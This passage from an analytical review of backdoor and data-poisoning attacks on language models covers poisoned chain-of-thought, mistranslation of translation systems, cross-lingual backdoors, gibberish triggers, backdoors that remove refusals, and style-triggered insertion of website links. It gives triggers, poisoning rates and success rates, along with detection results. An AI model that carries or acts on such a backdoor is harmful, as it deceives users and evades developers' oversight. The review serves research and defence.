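The reason seems to be that the adapted attack's demonstrations leave out a step. In the film example, the reasoning arrives at 4, but the answer is given as 8.4 with no step connecting them. Xiang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to interpret the trigger phrase. Given BadChain's demonstrations, it usually described the multiplication correctly. Given those of the adapted attack, it replied that the phrase had no significant role and that some answers had been changed, though not consistently. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is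 weak evidence of the cause, but here it fits the success rates.

This is strong evidence that one demonstration attack stops working when it is moved from sentiment to reasoning without a redesign. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the task, because the target changed too. On SST-2 the target was always "positive", while on the reasoning datasets the model had to derive a new answer each time from a rule that the demonstrations never stated. The adapted attack might have done much better on CSQA if the target had always been the letter C, but Xiang and colleagues didn't report such a test.

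BadPrompt, ProAttack and LLMBkd also differ from the DecodingTrust attack in that they train the victim model on poisoned examples, whereas a demonstration attack relies on a handful of examples that the model reads once. Training might or might not succeed where eight demonstrations fail. BadChain is also a redesign of the failed attack, and adding one step raised the attack success rate from 4.8% to 97.0%. An attack's failure on a new task is therefore weak evidence about how well a modified version would do.

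### Associative, passive and active attacks

Since late 2024, developers have released models such as OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that they train to reason at length without demonstrations in the prompt. The reasoning usually appears in a separate block before the answer. An attacker can therefore poison the reasoning in the training data. Many developers include public collections of worked solutions in that data. *Critical-CoT* (2026) describes an attack like BadChain that works through fine-tuning. A small poisoned dataset teaches the model to insert a malicious step and reach a wrong answer when the trigger appears.

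Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reasoning*, survey these attacks and sort them into three classes by what happens to the reasoning:

- In an associative attack, the trigger leads directly to the attacker's output and the model bypasses its reasoning. One example is BoT, short for "Breaking of Thought", which makes a reasoning model answer at once.
- In a passive attack, the model reasons but follows a rule or a corrupted line of thought that the attacker has planted, whether in an instruction or through training.
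- In an active attack, the model infers a faulty pattern from examples and applies it to new questions. BadChain belongs here.

The classes are useful for describing an attack's effect, but the boundaries between them are unclear. The survey classifies the DecodingTrust attack as passive. This fits one of that evaluation's experiments, in which the prompt stated what the trigger meant and GPT-4 responded accordingly every time. It fits the other experiments poorly, because the model had to infer the meaning from altered demonstrations, as with BadChain. Some attacks listed as active corrupt a model's reasoning directly and, as the survey describes them, need no trigger, so they aren't backdoor attacks in the sense used so far.

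Hu and colleagues' survey also argues that attack success rate and clean accuracy are inadequate measures for this kind of attack, because the answer can be right even when the attack has worked. *BadReasoner* (2025), for example, describes a backdoor meant to waste the victim's time and computing power. It makes a model reason for much longer than necessary while its answers stay about as accurate as before. *BadThink* (2025) reports a similar attack that made the reasoning more than 17 times as long on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

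Researchers can choose a success criterion that matches the attack's aim. For BoT, they count the triggered questions on which the model skips its reasoning, and separately the ordinary questions on which it still reasons. For an overthinking attack, they can compare the length of the reasoning with and without the trigger. These measures still fit the general form of attack success rate that Fendley and colleagues proposed, with a success function applied to the reasoning instead of the answer.

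### Poisoned reasoning with correct answers

Developers can find wrong answers in a training set fairly easily by checking them against known solutions. Two teams with some members in common therefore tried to poison only the reasoning, leaving every question and final answer unchanged. One team mostly failed to change the model's answers, while the other largely succeeded.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions plus their poisoned examples. In each poisoned example, the reasoning starts on one problem, switches to another on the claim that the two are equivalent, and solves the second, but the final answer is the correct one for the original problem. The main experiment used four similar-looking problems about the remainders of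 very large products. The problem itself is the trigger, so the attack needs no special word or phrase.

The links were also meant to form a chain. If one example leads from problem A to problem B and another from B to C, the model might go from A to C, even though no single example does. This happened only occasionally.

With 17.4% of the training data poisoned, the model's reasoning ended on the wrong problem in 63.75% of tests, but its answer addressed the wrong problem in only 14%. The model still gave the right answer 68% of the time, compared with 73% in a run with too little poison to divert any reasoning. In a variant that repeated an artificial marker before the poisoned reasoning and at the start of the answer, 19.25% of answers addressed the wrong problem. On two sets of programming problems, the figure was 8 to 9%.

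Foerster and colleagues suggest that reasoning models have an emergent robustness to such poison. They observed that when a model reached the marker that opens the answer block, it often went back to the original problem as if it had not done the earlier reasoning. They also saw models reject the false link by arguing against it, but this was rare. In the run with the most poison, models openly debated the link in 17 of 680 cases.

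Foerster and colleagues' discussion points to a simpler explanation. Every poisoned example paired diverted reasoning with a correct answer, so training rewarded the model for ignoring the diversion. A further test supports this explanation. When they also made the answers wrong for the last link in the chain, 84% of the answers for that link were poisoned, while the links with correct answers stayed at about 14%. The original result is therefore weak evidence of how well reasoning would protect a model against an attacker who can also change the answers.

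Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) needed far less poison in *Thought-Transfer*. They trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions, after altering the reasoning in ten of them. The altered reasoning still solved the problem correctly but included unrelated material, such as praise for an invented chemistry textbook. They then asked the model questions on a subject absent from the training data. The subject of the question acts as the trigger, though they call the method targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor.

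| What the attacker wanted | Subject of the altered solutions | Subject of the test questions | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the invented textbook | Chemistry | Chemistry study materials | 79% |
| Recommend a particular privacy service | Chemistry | Online privacy | 69% |
| Repeat a false idea about a chemical property | Chemistry | Chemistry | 43% |
| Overstate how anonymous such privacy services make users | Chemistry | Online privacy | 22% |

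The untrained base model did none of these things, and in the two chemistry experiments the poisoned model did not do them on other subjects. A separate programming experiment used 200 altered solutions out of 20,000, and the model named the wrong software library in 98% of its answers.

The poisoned models also scored 6 to 13 points higher than the base model on three reasoning tests, so a developer would have had good reason to keep the data. Because the base model had received no reasoning training, the gain shows only that the ten poisoned examples did not cancel the benefit of the other 990.

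The result probably differs from Foerster and colleagues' 14% because their model was trained on correct answers to the problems under attack, while the new training data for Chaudhari and colleagues' model had no answers about online privacy and so nothing that contradicted the altered reasoning. An advertisement also doesn't require the model to get anything wrong. The false ideas conflicted with what the model had learned in its original training, and they succeeded at most about half as often as the advertisements.

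The experiments with false ideas also come closer than earlier work to a clean-label attack that teaches a model something untrue. Every final answer in the training data was correct, but each example was only partly clean because the model also learns to write the reasoning, which contained the false claim.

### Whether longer reasoning helps the attacker

Xiang and colleagues concluded that models with stronger reasoning are more susceptible to BadChain. Of the four models they tested, GPT-4 was the most accurate and the easiest to attack. *DecodingTrust* likewise found GPT-4 more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to altered demonstrations, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency from a later benchmark. This is plausible for attacks through the prompt, because a model that is better at picking up patterns from examples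 will also pick up patterns that an attacker inserts.

However, four models are too few to establish a trend, and the order of the other three doesn't fit this one well. Without an attack, PaLM2 averaged 62% on the six datasets with standard prompting, compared with 73% for GPT-3.5, yet PaLM2 had a slightly higher ASR.

Xiang and colleagues also found that self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over ten answers, gave an equal or higher ASR in 41 of 48 comparisons. They attribute this to better use of the model's reasoning ability, but the arithmetic of voting may be enough to explain it. If a model follows the inserted step in 80% of its attempts, a majority of ten will nearly always follow it, but if it does so in fewer than half, the vote should tend to suppress the attack. Only Llama2 on Letter had an ASR below 50%, and there voting lowered the rate from 40% to 37% with one trigger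 and left it at 36% with the other.

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning length more directly by limiting how many tokens (words or parts of words) their poisoned model could write before answering. The textbook advertisement succeeded about 80% of the time at every limit. For the false idea, raising the limit from 512 to 2,048 tokens lowered the ASR by 12 points because the model began to correct itself, but at 4,096 tokens and above it returned to the false idea. They also trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data, and the larger ones were better at reasoning and easier to attack.

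A model can also reject the attacker's step because the result makes no sense. In one of BadChain's failures, GPT-4 carried out the multiplication, got 126% for a quantity that could not exceed 100%, and did not use the result. An attack that produces plausible numbers would not fail this way.

BoT suppresses a model's reasoning. Hu and colleagues report in their survey that it lowers accuracy much more on expert-level mathematics than on basic problems, which a model can often solve without intermediate steps.

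Some backdoors depend on the model's reasoning. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) attacked reasoning models that act as coding agents, editing files and running commands for a user. The poisoned training examples included a short piece of reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. The attack succeeded up to 96.2% of the time when the training examples included this reasoning, and almost never when they didn't. As with BadChain, a written step seems to help the model get from the trigger to the unwanted behaviour.

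### Whether the reasoning reveals the attack

The design that Syros and colleagues found necessary also leaves evidence of the attack, because the model writes that it has recognised the trigger. BadChain's extra step is visible too, appearing in the working on a GSM8K problem as a multiplication by 2.1 that the question does not call for. On StrategyQA the step is less conspicuous, because the model only reverses a conclusion.

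Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, tested automatic detection of BadChain on newer models, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with between 8 and 70 billion parameters, using all of its datasets except MATH. They started from the observation that the inserted reasoning reads fluently but that a model would be very unlikely to write it without the altered prompt. For each token $r_t$ of the reasoning, they compute

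$$s_t=\log P(r_t\mid \mathbf{x},\,r_{<t})-\log P(r_t\mid r_{<t})$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the whole prompt and $r_{<t}$ is the reasoning so far. The score is high if the prompt makes the token much more likely than the preceding reasoning alone would. Any question makes a relevant answer somewhat more likely, so the method subtracts a constant from each score. It then keeps a running total of the results and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

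They compared this with ONION, which looks for unnatural words in the input, and with Chain-of-Scrutiny, which checks whether a model's reasoning is consistent with its answer. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked case looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the string trigger, the results were:

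| Method | GSM8K | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chain-of-Scrutiny | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| ONION | 0.57 | 0.69 |

The consistency check found the unexplained multiplication easily but did worse on reversed true-or-false answers, which is consistent with the multiplication being more conspicuous. STAR did well on both. A near-perfect AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but a defender still has to find it. Against a related attack through the system's instructions, STAR's AUROC on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was also close to 1, but its F1 score was 0.61. F1 penalises both missed attacks and false alarms at the chosen threshold.

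The reasoning can also mislead an inspector about the answer. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, most of the diverted reasoning was followed by an answer to the original problem, so an alarm based on the reasoning would often have rejected a correct result. Some answers, however, were worded as answers to the original problem but used a number from the diverted reasoning, without mentioning the other problem. BoT leaves no reasoning to inspect, although missing reasoning is itself a warning in a model that normally reasons.

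Finding poisoned reasoning before training is even harder, because clean solutions also contain false starts and detours. When Foerster and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to look for logical inconsistencies, it flagged 63.8% of the poisoned examples in one of the programming sets but also 43.9% of the clean ones. Chaudhari and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the consistency of each solution. At a threshold that discarded 14% of the clean solutions, this method caught 41% of the poisoned ones in which the foreign material was appended, and 18% of those in which a language model had blended it into the argument.

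## Experiments on machine translation

In November 2024, Das and colleagues wrote that none of the methods they listed had been evaluated on translation. Researchers had by then been attacking translation systems for about four years. The early experiments targeted systems built only to translate, and their success rates are now only of historical interest. But they tested whether an attacker can change one phrase in a text and leave the rest intact, which experiments on classifiers can't test.

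### Changing one phrase

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, poisoned parallel text, the pairs of matching sentences from which a translation system learns. Their main aim was to make a German-to-English system translate the German for "immigrant" as "illegal immigrant". The trigger is an ordinary word, so any user might activate the backdoor without the attacker touching the input. They made each poisoned pair by taking a real pair and adding "illegal" to only the English sentence. They counted an attack as successful only if the exact false phrase appeared in the translation.

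The attacker can't edit the training data directly but can publish bilingual web pages for developers' software to collect. A poisoned translation pair has one altered word and still looks like a good translation. In a trial with news pages, a standard collection tool accepted 35% of the poisoned pairs, compared with 42% of the same pairs without the change.

For their largest test, they retrained the German-to-English system that had won a 2019 competition, using 29.6 million sentence pairs:

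| Poisoned pairs | Share of training pairs | ASR | BLEU on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | not reported | 40.7 |
| 512 | 0.0017% | 0.9% | 40.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.0035% | 15.6% | 40.7 |
| 2,048 | 0.0069% | 53.0% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 0.014% | 87.3% | 40.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.028% | 96.4% | 40.6 |

BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, hardly changed. The lack of a baseline from an unattacked system matters little here, because such a system probably did not add "illegal" more often than the system with 512 poisoned pairs did.

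On the small dataset, which had about 197,000 pairs, 16 poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate above 60%. The dataset's size is only one possible reason so few were enough. Xu and colleagues had also removed every correct translation of "immigrant" from it, whereas the large dataset contained 6,356. When they added 16 correct examples to the small dataset, the attack needed about twice as many poisoned pairs to reach a success rate of 80%. Souly and colleagues found that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size, but this may not extend to common words, because a larger dataset also contains more correct examples of them.

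The timing of the attack mattered too. Xu and colleagues poisoned a system's first round of training, then fine-tuned it on clean data that included correct translations of the trigger. The average success rate never exceeded 3%, though that average includes attacks with as few as two poisoned pairs. When they instead fine-tuned the released competition winner on poisoned data, 32 poisoned pairs were enough for a success rate of nearly 80%. Kurita and colleagues' backdoor had survived clean fine-tuning on film reviews, but they had adjusted the model's parameters so that it would, which an attacker who only publishes web pages can't do.

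Anyone who suspects this attack can search the training data for the mistranslated phrase. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace and colleagues tried to defeat such a search. They trained a small German-to-English system on 160,239 sentence pairs. Besides the "fish burger" mistranslation, they tried to make the system translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". When the poisoned examples contained the phrases openly, just over 30 were enough for a 100% success rate on 36 test sentences. To conceal the attack, they used an algorithm that replaced words in the examples until neither the German for "iced" nor the English "hot" remained, though "coffee" could stay. The concealed attack began to work only with more than 50 examples, and 150 gave a success rate of just over 40%. The paper reports no BLEU scores for these systems, so the effect on ordinary translation is unknown.

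Wallace and colleagues considered translation much harder to poison than sentiment analysis, because each source sentence is closely tied to its translation. Their results only partly support this. When the trigger phrases were visible in the poisoned examples, the sentiment attack reached 100% with 50 examples, and the translator was no harder to poison. With 50 concealed examples, the sentiment attack reached 49% for one trigger phrase, while the translation attack barely worked. The datasets and targets differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

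### Poisoning text in a single language

Developers often have far more English text than paired German and English text. In back-translation, they use a second model to translate English sentences into German, then train the German-to-English system on the resulting pairs. An attacker might therefore need to poison only the English text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, tried this by adding a word before a name or noun, as in "dopey Albert Einstein". The reverse model usually translates "dopey" into German as well, so the resulting pair is a correct translation and doesn't teach the system to add the insult where the German has none. Because reverse models sometimes skip a word, Wang and colleagues also tried a filtered version of the attack, keeping only sentences whose German translation had lost the added word.

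The next table gives their results with 1,024 poisoned sentences, about 0.26% of a small training set. They counted an attack as successful if the added word appeared anywhere in the translation.

| Phrase the attacker wanted | ASR without filtering | ASR with filtering |
|---|---|---|
| "dopey Albert Einstein" | 68.8% | 50.4% |
| "madman Van Gogh" | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| "wholesome cigarette" | 55.6% | 53.5% |
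| "flat earth" | 2.6% | 40.1% |

The filter helped only with "flat earth". Both words are common in the clean data, so the attack had to compete with many correct translations, as it did with "immigrant". Some of these successes may be ordinary translations, because a sentence about the earth can legitimately contain "flat" and the table gives no rate for an unattacked system. BLEU was between 22.7 and 23.7 for all eight attacks.

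The filter mattered more at a larger scale. With five million sentence pairs and five million English sentences, the unfiltered attack on "Albert Einstein" succeeded 0.7% of the time. The filtered attack reached 43% even when the developers gave the genuine pairs eight times their normal weight. Without that extra weight, the system under the filtered attack had a BLEU of 33.5, compared with 33.1 for a clean one. Filtering with Google Translate worked almost as well as filtering with the developers' own reverse model, so the attacker doesn't need that model.

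### A word, a whole sentence or an early stop

Sun and colleagues' translation models learned a fixed four-word sentence almost perfectly. Chen, Cheng and Huang got less consistent results in *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023). They attacked translation from English into German and Czech, using a particular surname as the trigger. To poison a sentence pair, they replaced "him" or "her" in the English sentence with the surname.

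One attack aimed to make the translation system replace a surname with a slur, and any output containing the slur counted as a success. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, the attack succeeded 96.7% of the time for German and 93.6% for Czech, while BLEU fell by 0.02 and 0.03 respectively. At 0.02%, or about 900 poisoned pairs for German and 200 for Czech, it still succeeded 90.3% and 81.4% of the time. The German test had only 91 sentences, but the attack at the 0.2% rate also worked on 93.8% of 1,000 real tweets containing the surname.

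Systems already trained on clean data were harder to attack. At the lower poisoning rate, the slur appeared in only 31.3% of German and 35.6% of Czech outputs. This seems to conflict with Xu and colleagues' success in poisoning the fine-tuning stage. Chen and colleagues suggest that their systems had too few training updates to learn a trigger and a target word that were both new to them.

Making the German system replace its whole translation with a four-word political slogan was harder still. Substituting the surname in ordinary sentences, as before, hardly ever produced the slogan. The best version added two-word inputs, each containing a random word and the surname, and paired them with the slogan. This attack succeeded 99.5% of the time when the surname opened the test sentence, 46.0% when it was in a random position and 28.5% when it came last. The surname is always near the start of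 a two-word input, so the system may have learned to respond to it mainly there. Sun and colleagues also used at least five times as large a share of poisoned data, which may be another reason for their better results.

Chen and colleagues also trained the German system to stop translating when it reached the surname. The output ended exactly there for 88.2% of tweets with the surname as the second word, but for none with the surname as the first word.

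Translation models split rare words into pieces, and a backdoor can be triggered by one of those pieces. After Chen and colleagues poisoned three surnames with the same ending so that they produced a slur, 12 other words with that ending produced it too. With three times as much poisoned data, the number rose to 58.

### How a backdoor passes between languages

Many translation systems use one model and one vocabulary of word pieces for several languages. In *Backdoor Attacks on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether poisoning the training data for one language pair could affect translation in another. Their model translated between English, Indonesian, Javanese, Malay, Tagalog and Tamil. They poisoned only the Malay-to-Javanese data, then looked for the attacker's word in translations from Indonesian to English. An attacker might choose a less common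 pair because few developers can read the languages and few tools can check the data.

Their explanation starts from the probability that the model translates a source word $s$ as a target word $t$:

$$p(t\mid s,\,c,\,l)$$

The model normally takes into account $s$, the context $c$, and a tag $l$ that identifies the language. Enough poisoned examples strengthen the link between $s$ and $t$, so the model may begin to ignore the context and the tag. Malay and Indonesian share many words, so a trigger from the Malay data can work in an Indonesian sentence.

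They used 1,024 poisoned pairs, about 0.001% of the 98.8 million pairs in the training set. For each trigger, they translated 100 Wikipedia sentences containing it and counted those in which the attacker's word appeared. With models trained from scratch, the average ASR was as follows:

| How the attacker made the poisoned pairs | Malay to Javanese | Indonesian to Javanese | Indonesian to English |
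|---|---|---|---|
| Added the trigger and the attacker's word to random pairs | 17.7% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| Replaced the correct translation of the trigger | 39.8% | 34.3% | 13.3% |
| Placed Indonesian and English pairs in the Malay and Javanese data | 27.4% | 16.7% | 19.9% |

BLEU for Indonesian to English stayed between 33.6 and 33.9, compared with 33.7 for an unattacked model. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 20%, which matches the last row. But the poisoned sentences in that row were already in Indonesian and English, so the model only had to ignore a wrong language tag. That method also cut BLEU for Malay to Javanese from 16.0 to 11.2, which developers might notice. The other two methods succeeded about 13 to 14% of the time and are better evidence of transfer.

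Adding more poisoned data did little to spread the backdoor. In another set of attacks, with 4,096 poisoned pairs, the average rate was 71.0% for Malay to Javanese but only 13.5% for Indonesian to English.

An experiment with Tamil shows how much this kind of transfer depends on spelling. Wang and colleagues poisoned the Tamil-to-Javanese data, using triggers in Tamil script. The attack succeeded almost 90% of the time on that pair and about 62% of the time from Tamil into English or Indonesian. It never succeeded from English to Indonesian, because English sentences don't contain Tamil words.

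In general-purpose language models, a backdoor can also pass between languages through the meaning of its trigger. *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) poisoned a fifth of the training instructions in one or two languages and tested the model in others. The trigger was a short sentence after the instruction, translated into each test language. Depending on the experiment, the model had to reply with a fixed insult, refuse to help or mention a particular brand.

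BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, learned the brand name from poisoned Spanish and Indonesian instructions. It then mentioned the brand in 99.8% of its responses to triggered instructions in French and 97.0% in Chinese, but in no more than 2% in German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai. He and colleagues attribute the failures to BLOOM's original training text, which did not include those five languages. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, was much more vulnerable. After training on poisoned French instructions alone, it refused an average of 99.5% of triggered requests across the languages tested.

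When the attack on BLOOM worked in a language that had not been poisoned, triggered instructions produced internal states closer to those of the poisoned languages than when it failed. This is consistent with the model having linked the attacker's output to the trigger's meaning. It would also explain why this backdoor could cross between scripts, unlike the Tamil backdoor.

The TuBA experiments used general instructions in 12 languages and did not test translation as a task. They checked clean performance mainly with multiple-choice tests rather than BLEU. A few of the instructions asked for a translation. In one example, the user asks BLOOM to translate a German greeting into English, and the model replies with the attacker's insult instead. The experiment gives no evidence that the attacker could have altered just one word of the translation.

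### Damaged translation and controlled translation

A backdoor can make a model worse at translation without giving the attacker any control over its output. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2023) provides an example. Its backdoors targeted only classification, and the researchers checked for side effects by having the twelve backdoored models translate ordinary German sentences into English.

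The largest drop in translation quality occurred in a 6-billion-parameter model with a backdoor for sentiment analysis. The attack on sentiment succeeded every time, but the model's BLEU on translation fell from 28.5 to 11.8. Across all twelve models, the change in BLEU ranged from a gain of 0.26 to a loss of 16.75. The study concludes that most models kept at least 75% of their performance on other tasks, but none of the four largest did so on translation.

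This damage occurred without the trigger, and the poison may not have caused it. Training on short classification labels might have harmed translation even if every label had been correct. Kandpal and colleagues compared each fine-tuned model only with the original. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on clean classification data would have shown whether the poison was responsible.

Xu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Their system gave the chosen mistranslation up to 96.4% of the time, while its BLEU on ordinary text stayed within 0.3 points of the clean score. On their smaller dataset, they also measured BLEU on sentences containing the trigger, using correct translations as the reference. The score tended to rise as they added poison, probably because the poisoned pairs were good translations apart from one word. This suggests the system translated the rest of each sentence well,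 which a count of malicious phrases can't measure.

Chen and colleagues' truncated sentences have features of both. The trigger determines when the damage occurs, and often where the translation stops, but the attacker can't use it to insert a false statement.

Xu, Wang, Wallace, Chen and their colleagues did not use a large general-purpose language model in any of their experiments on targeted mistranslation. In 2024, Wang and colleagues still chose an older design because language models of the time were worse at translating between many languages and cost more to train. People now routinely use large language models to translate, but these papers contain no results for the models of 2025 and 2026. Other researchers may have published some.

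Recent work on multilingual backdoors doesn't necessarily fill this gap, because a backdoor can respond to several languages without changing the meaning of a translation. *CL-Attack* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses passages that mix several languages as a trigger and reports success rates of nearly 100% on classification and generation. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor! A Study of Cross-lingual Backdoor Attacks in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) studies how backdoors pass between languages.

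An attack on a current model would also face conditions that the older experiments didn't test. The model was probably trained on many more correct translations of any common word, and its users phrase their requests in different ways. If Xu and colleagues' results carry over, an obscure name would be easier to attack than a word like "immigrant". They may not carry over, because the systems in those experiments only translated text and took no instructions.

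## Experiments on summaries and open-ended answers

An attacker may want a model that summarises documents or follows instructions to produce a fixed text, gibberish, a false statement, or fluent answers that lean for or against a person, product or cause. Researchers have tried all of these, but success at one is weak evidence that the others will work.

When a backdoor makes a model produce gibberish or a fixed sentence, the output doesn't depend on the question. The model can learn a single response, and a tester can search for that response, which an unattacked model almost never produces. A slanted answer has to fit the question. Slant is also a matter of degree, and unattacked models praise and criticise things too, so the tester has to measure how far the backdoor shifted the answers. A false claim conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, so the model may revert towards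 the truth. Chaudhari and colleagues' poisoned reasoning model, for instance, advertised an invented textbook far more readily than it repeated a false idea.

The early experiments used models that are now outdated. In *Spinning Language Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained summarisers to slant a summary when the article mentioned a chosen name. In 2023, Wan and colleagues found that poisoning some instruction tasks damaged a model's performance on unseen tasks, though the models mostly produced broken output instead of the attacker's text. Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), by Yan and colleagues, steered the tone of answers on a chosen topic. The attacker has a capable model answer questions on that topic with an instruction such as "be negative", then trains the victim model on the questions and answers without the instruction. The victim learns to behave as if the instruction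 were always there.

### Gibberish from a few hundred documents

Souly and colleagues carried out the largest test of backdoors that produce meaningless output, in a joint project by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic. They found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size they tried. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

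They measured success with perplexity, which for a text of $m$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_m$ is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\log p(w_k\mid w_1,\dots,w_{k-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that each token was, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 ordinary excerpts, once with the trigger and once without, and the researchers calculated the difference in perplexity. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. All the models trained with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with an increase above 200.

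This measure doesn't need a judge model, and the continuations without the trigger show that the models still wrote normally. In the runs with 100 documents, perplexity did not rise when the trigger was present, so the trigger doesn't cause gibberish by itself.

"Near-constant" is a fair but loose description. The study tested nothing between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, so the number needed could differ by a factor of two between model sizes without changing the headline result. Anthropic's published training curves show more detail. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, and the 600-million-parameter model after roughly 150 to 250. With 250 documents, the smallest model's perplexity also rose only about half as much as the largest model's. If anything, the larger models were slightly easier to attack, which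 fits the researchers' suggestion that large models learn from fewer examples.

Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor that switches from English to German by resuming the training of Pythia, a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, and varying the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The number of poisoned examples seen so far again predicted success much better than the share did. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier data. They compared only three mixtures and did not derive a general rule.

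They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5, both released before 2025, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples mattered most there too. This backdoor aims to remove refusals rather than change the content of ordinary answers. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) extended the same aim to conversations of several turns, where the trigger is a word in the model's own earlier reply. At a poisoning rate of 5%, a Mistral model complied every time it had written the word, but it wrote the word in only about half of the conversations.

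Anthropic says the near-constant number of documents may not hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to instil. Gibberish is an especially easy target because no part of the output has to be right. The company also doubts that the number of documents is an attacker's main obstacle. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer, but getting any chosen page into the training data is difficult.

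### A fixed response to every instruction

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, ran the same attacks on classification and on free text. They fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters (Llama 2, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, all released before 2025) and poisoned about 1% of the data each time. The classifiers sorted news items by topic and questions by type. In the instruction task, the attacker wanted one fixed response to every triggered instruction. The ranges below cover the four models:

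| Attack | Trigger | ASR, news topics | ASR, question types | ASR, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A rare character string | 59–98% | 98–100% | 0–1% |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Two words in different parts of the prompt | 56–98% | 82–99% | 86–92% |
| VPI | A fixed opening phrase | 99–100% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| Paraesthesia (the new attack) | An emotional style | 98–100% | 100% | 99–100% |

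BadNets works on classifiers but fails on free text with the same models and poisoning rate. The other attacks carried over almost completely, so free text by itself can't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues suggest that one rare string doesn't reliably steer a model towards a whole sentence. In *AutoBackdoor*, however, rare-word triggers succeeded 77 to 99% of the time with 100 poisoned examples, about 9% of the data. The target was a brand name rather than a whole sentence, and either that or the poisoning rate could have affected the result.

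In the original VPI method, the topic of the question activates the backdoor. Both studies instead use a fixed phrase at the start of the instruction as the trigger, so their VPI results are not evidence about the original method.

In the instruction task, Liu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the output's BERTScore against the attacker's fixed response exceeded 0.85. BERTScore compares two texts using a language model's internal vectors, so it can recognise similar wording. They do not report how often an unattacked model's output passes this test, but such a model would hardly ever write the attacker's response by chance. They also applied the threshold to ordinary answers, where it works badly. Only 16 to 19% of the answers from unattacked models passed, because a good answer can differ a great deal from the reference. A backdoored model could become noticeably worse without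 changing that figure much.

The emotional trigger also has a weakness that the clean scores don't show. When the researchers added only emojis to 500 neutral instructions, the backdoor activated in 31% of cases on average. Adding capital letters and repeated punctuation as well raised this to 45%. They present this as evidence that the trigger is more than a set of surface features, since a full emotional rewrite succeeded 98% of the time. But many people write with emojis and exclamation marks, and they would set off the backdoor by accident.

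### A fixed sentence inside a normal answer

An attacker may prefer to add to the answer rather than replace it. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) designed such an attack, BadStyle, in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*. When the input is in a particular style, the model answers as usual but includes a sentence that sends the reader to a website. The attacker supplies the model and doesn't know what customers will use it for.

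The sentence an attacker adds is hard to teach because it is a small part of the output. If an answer has 190 tokens and the added sentence has 10, the sentence contributes 10 of the 200 terms in the usual training loss. A model can therefore reach a low training loss while mostly leaving the sentence out. Wei and colleagues added one term to the objective that scores only the attacker's sentence and another that penalises the sentence in answers to ordinary inputs.

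They trained add-ons for four models on 500 general instructions, at a poisoning rate of 20%, and tested them on 200 more. The change in the objective mattered most for Llama 3.1, a model from 2024 with 8 billion parameters:

| Style used as trigger | ASR, usual objective | ASR, extended objective | False activations, extended objective | Average ASR over ten training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
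| Biblical | 50.5% | 96.0% | 1.0% | 68.4% |
| Poetic | 10.5% | 73.5% | 0.5% | 73.5% |
| Shakespearean | 11.0% | 94.0% | 7.5% | 89.7% |
| Informal | 8.0% | 90.5% | 5.0% | 49.3% |
| Legal | 2.0% | 63.0% | 13.0% | 62.7% |
| Step-by-step | 1.5% | 94.0% | 3.0% | 92.5% |

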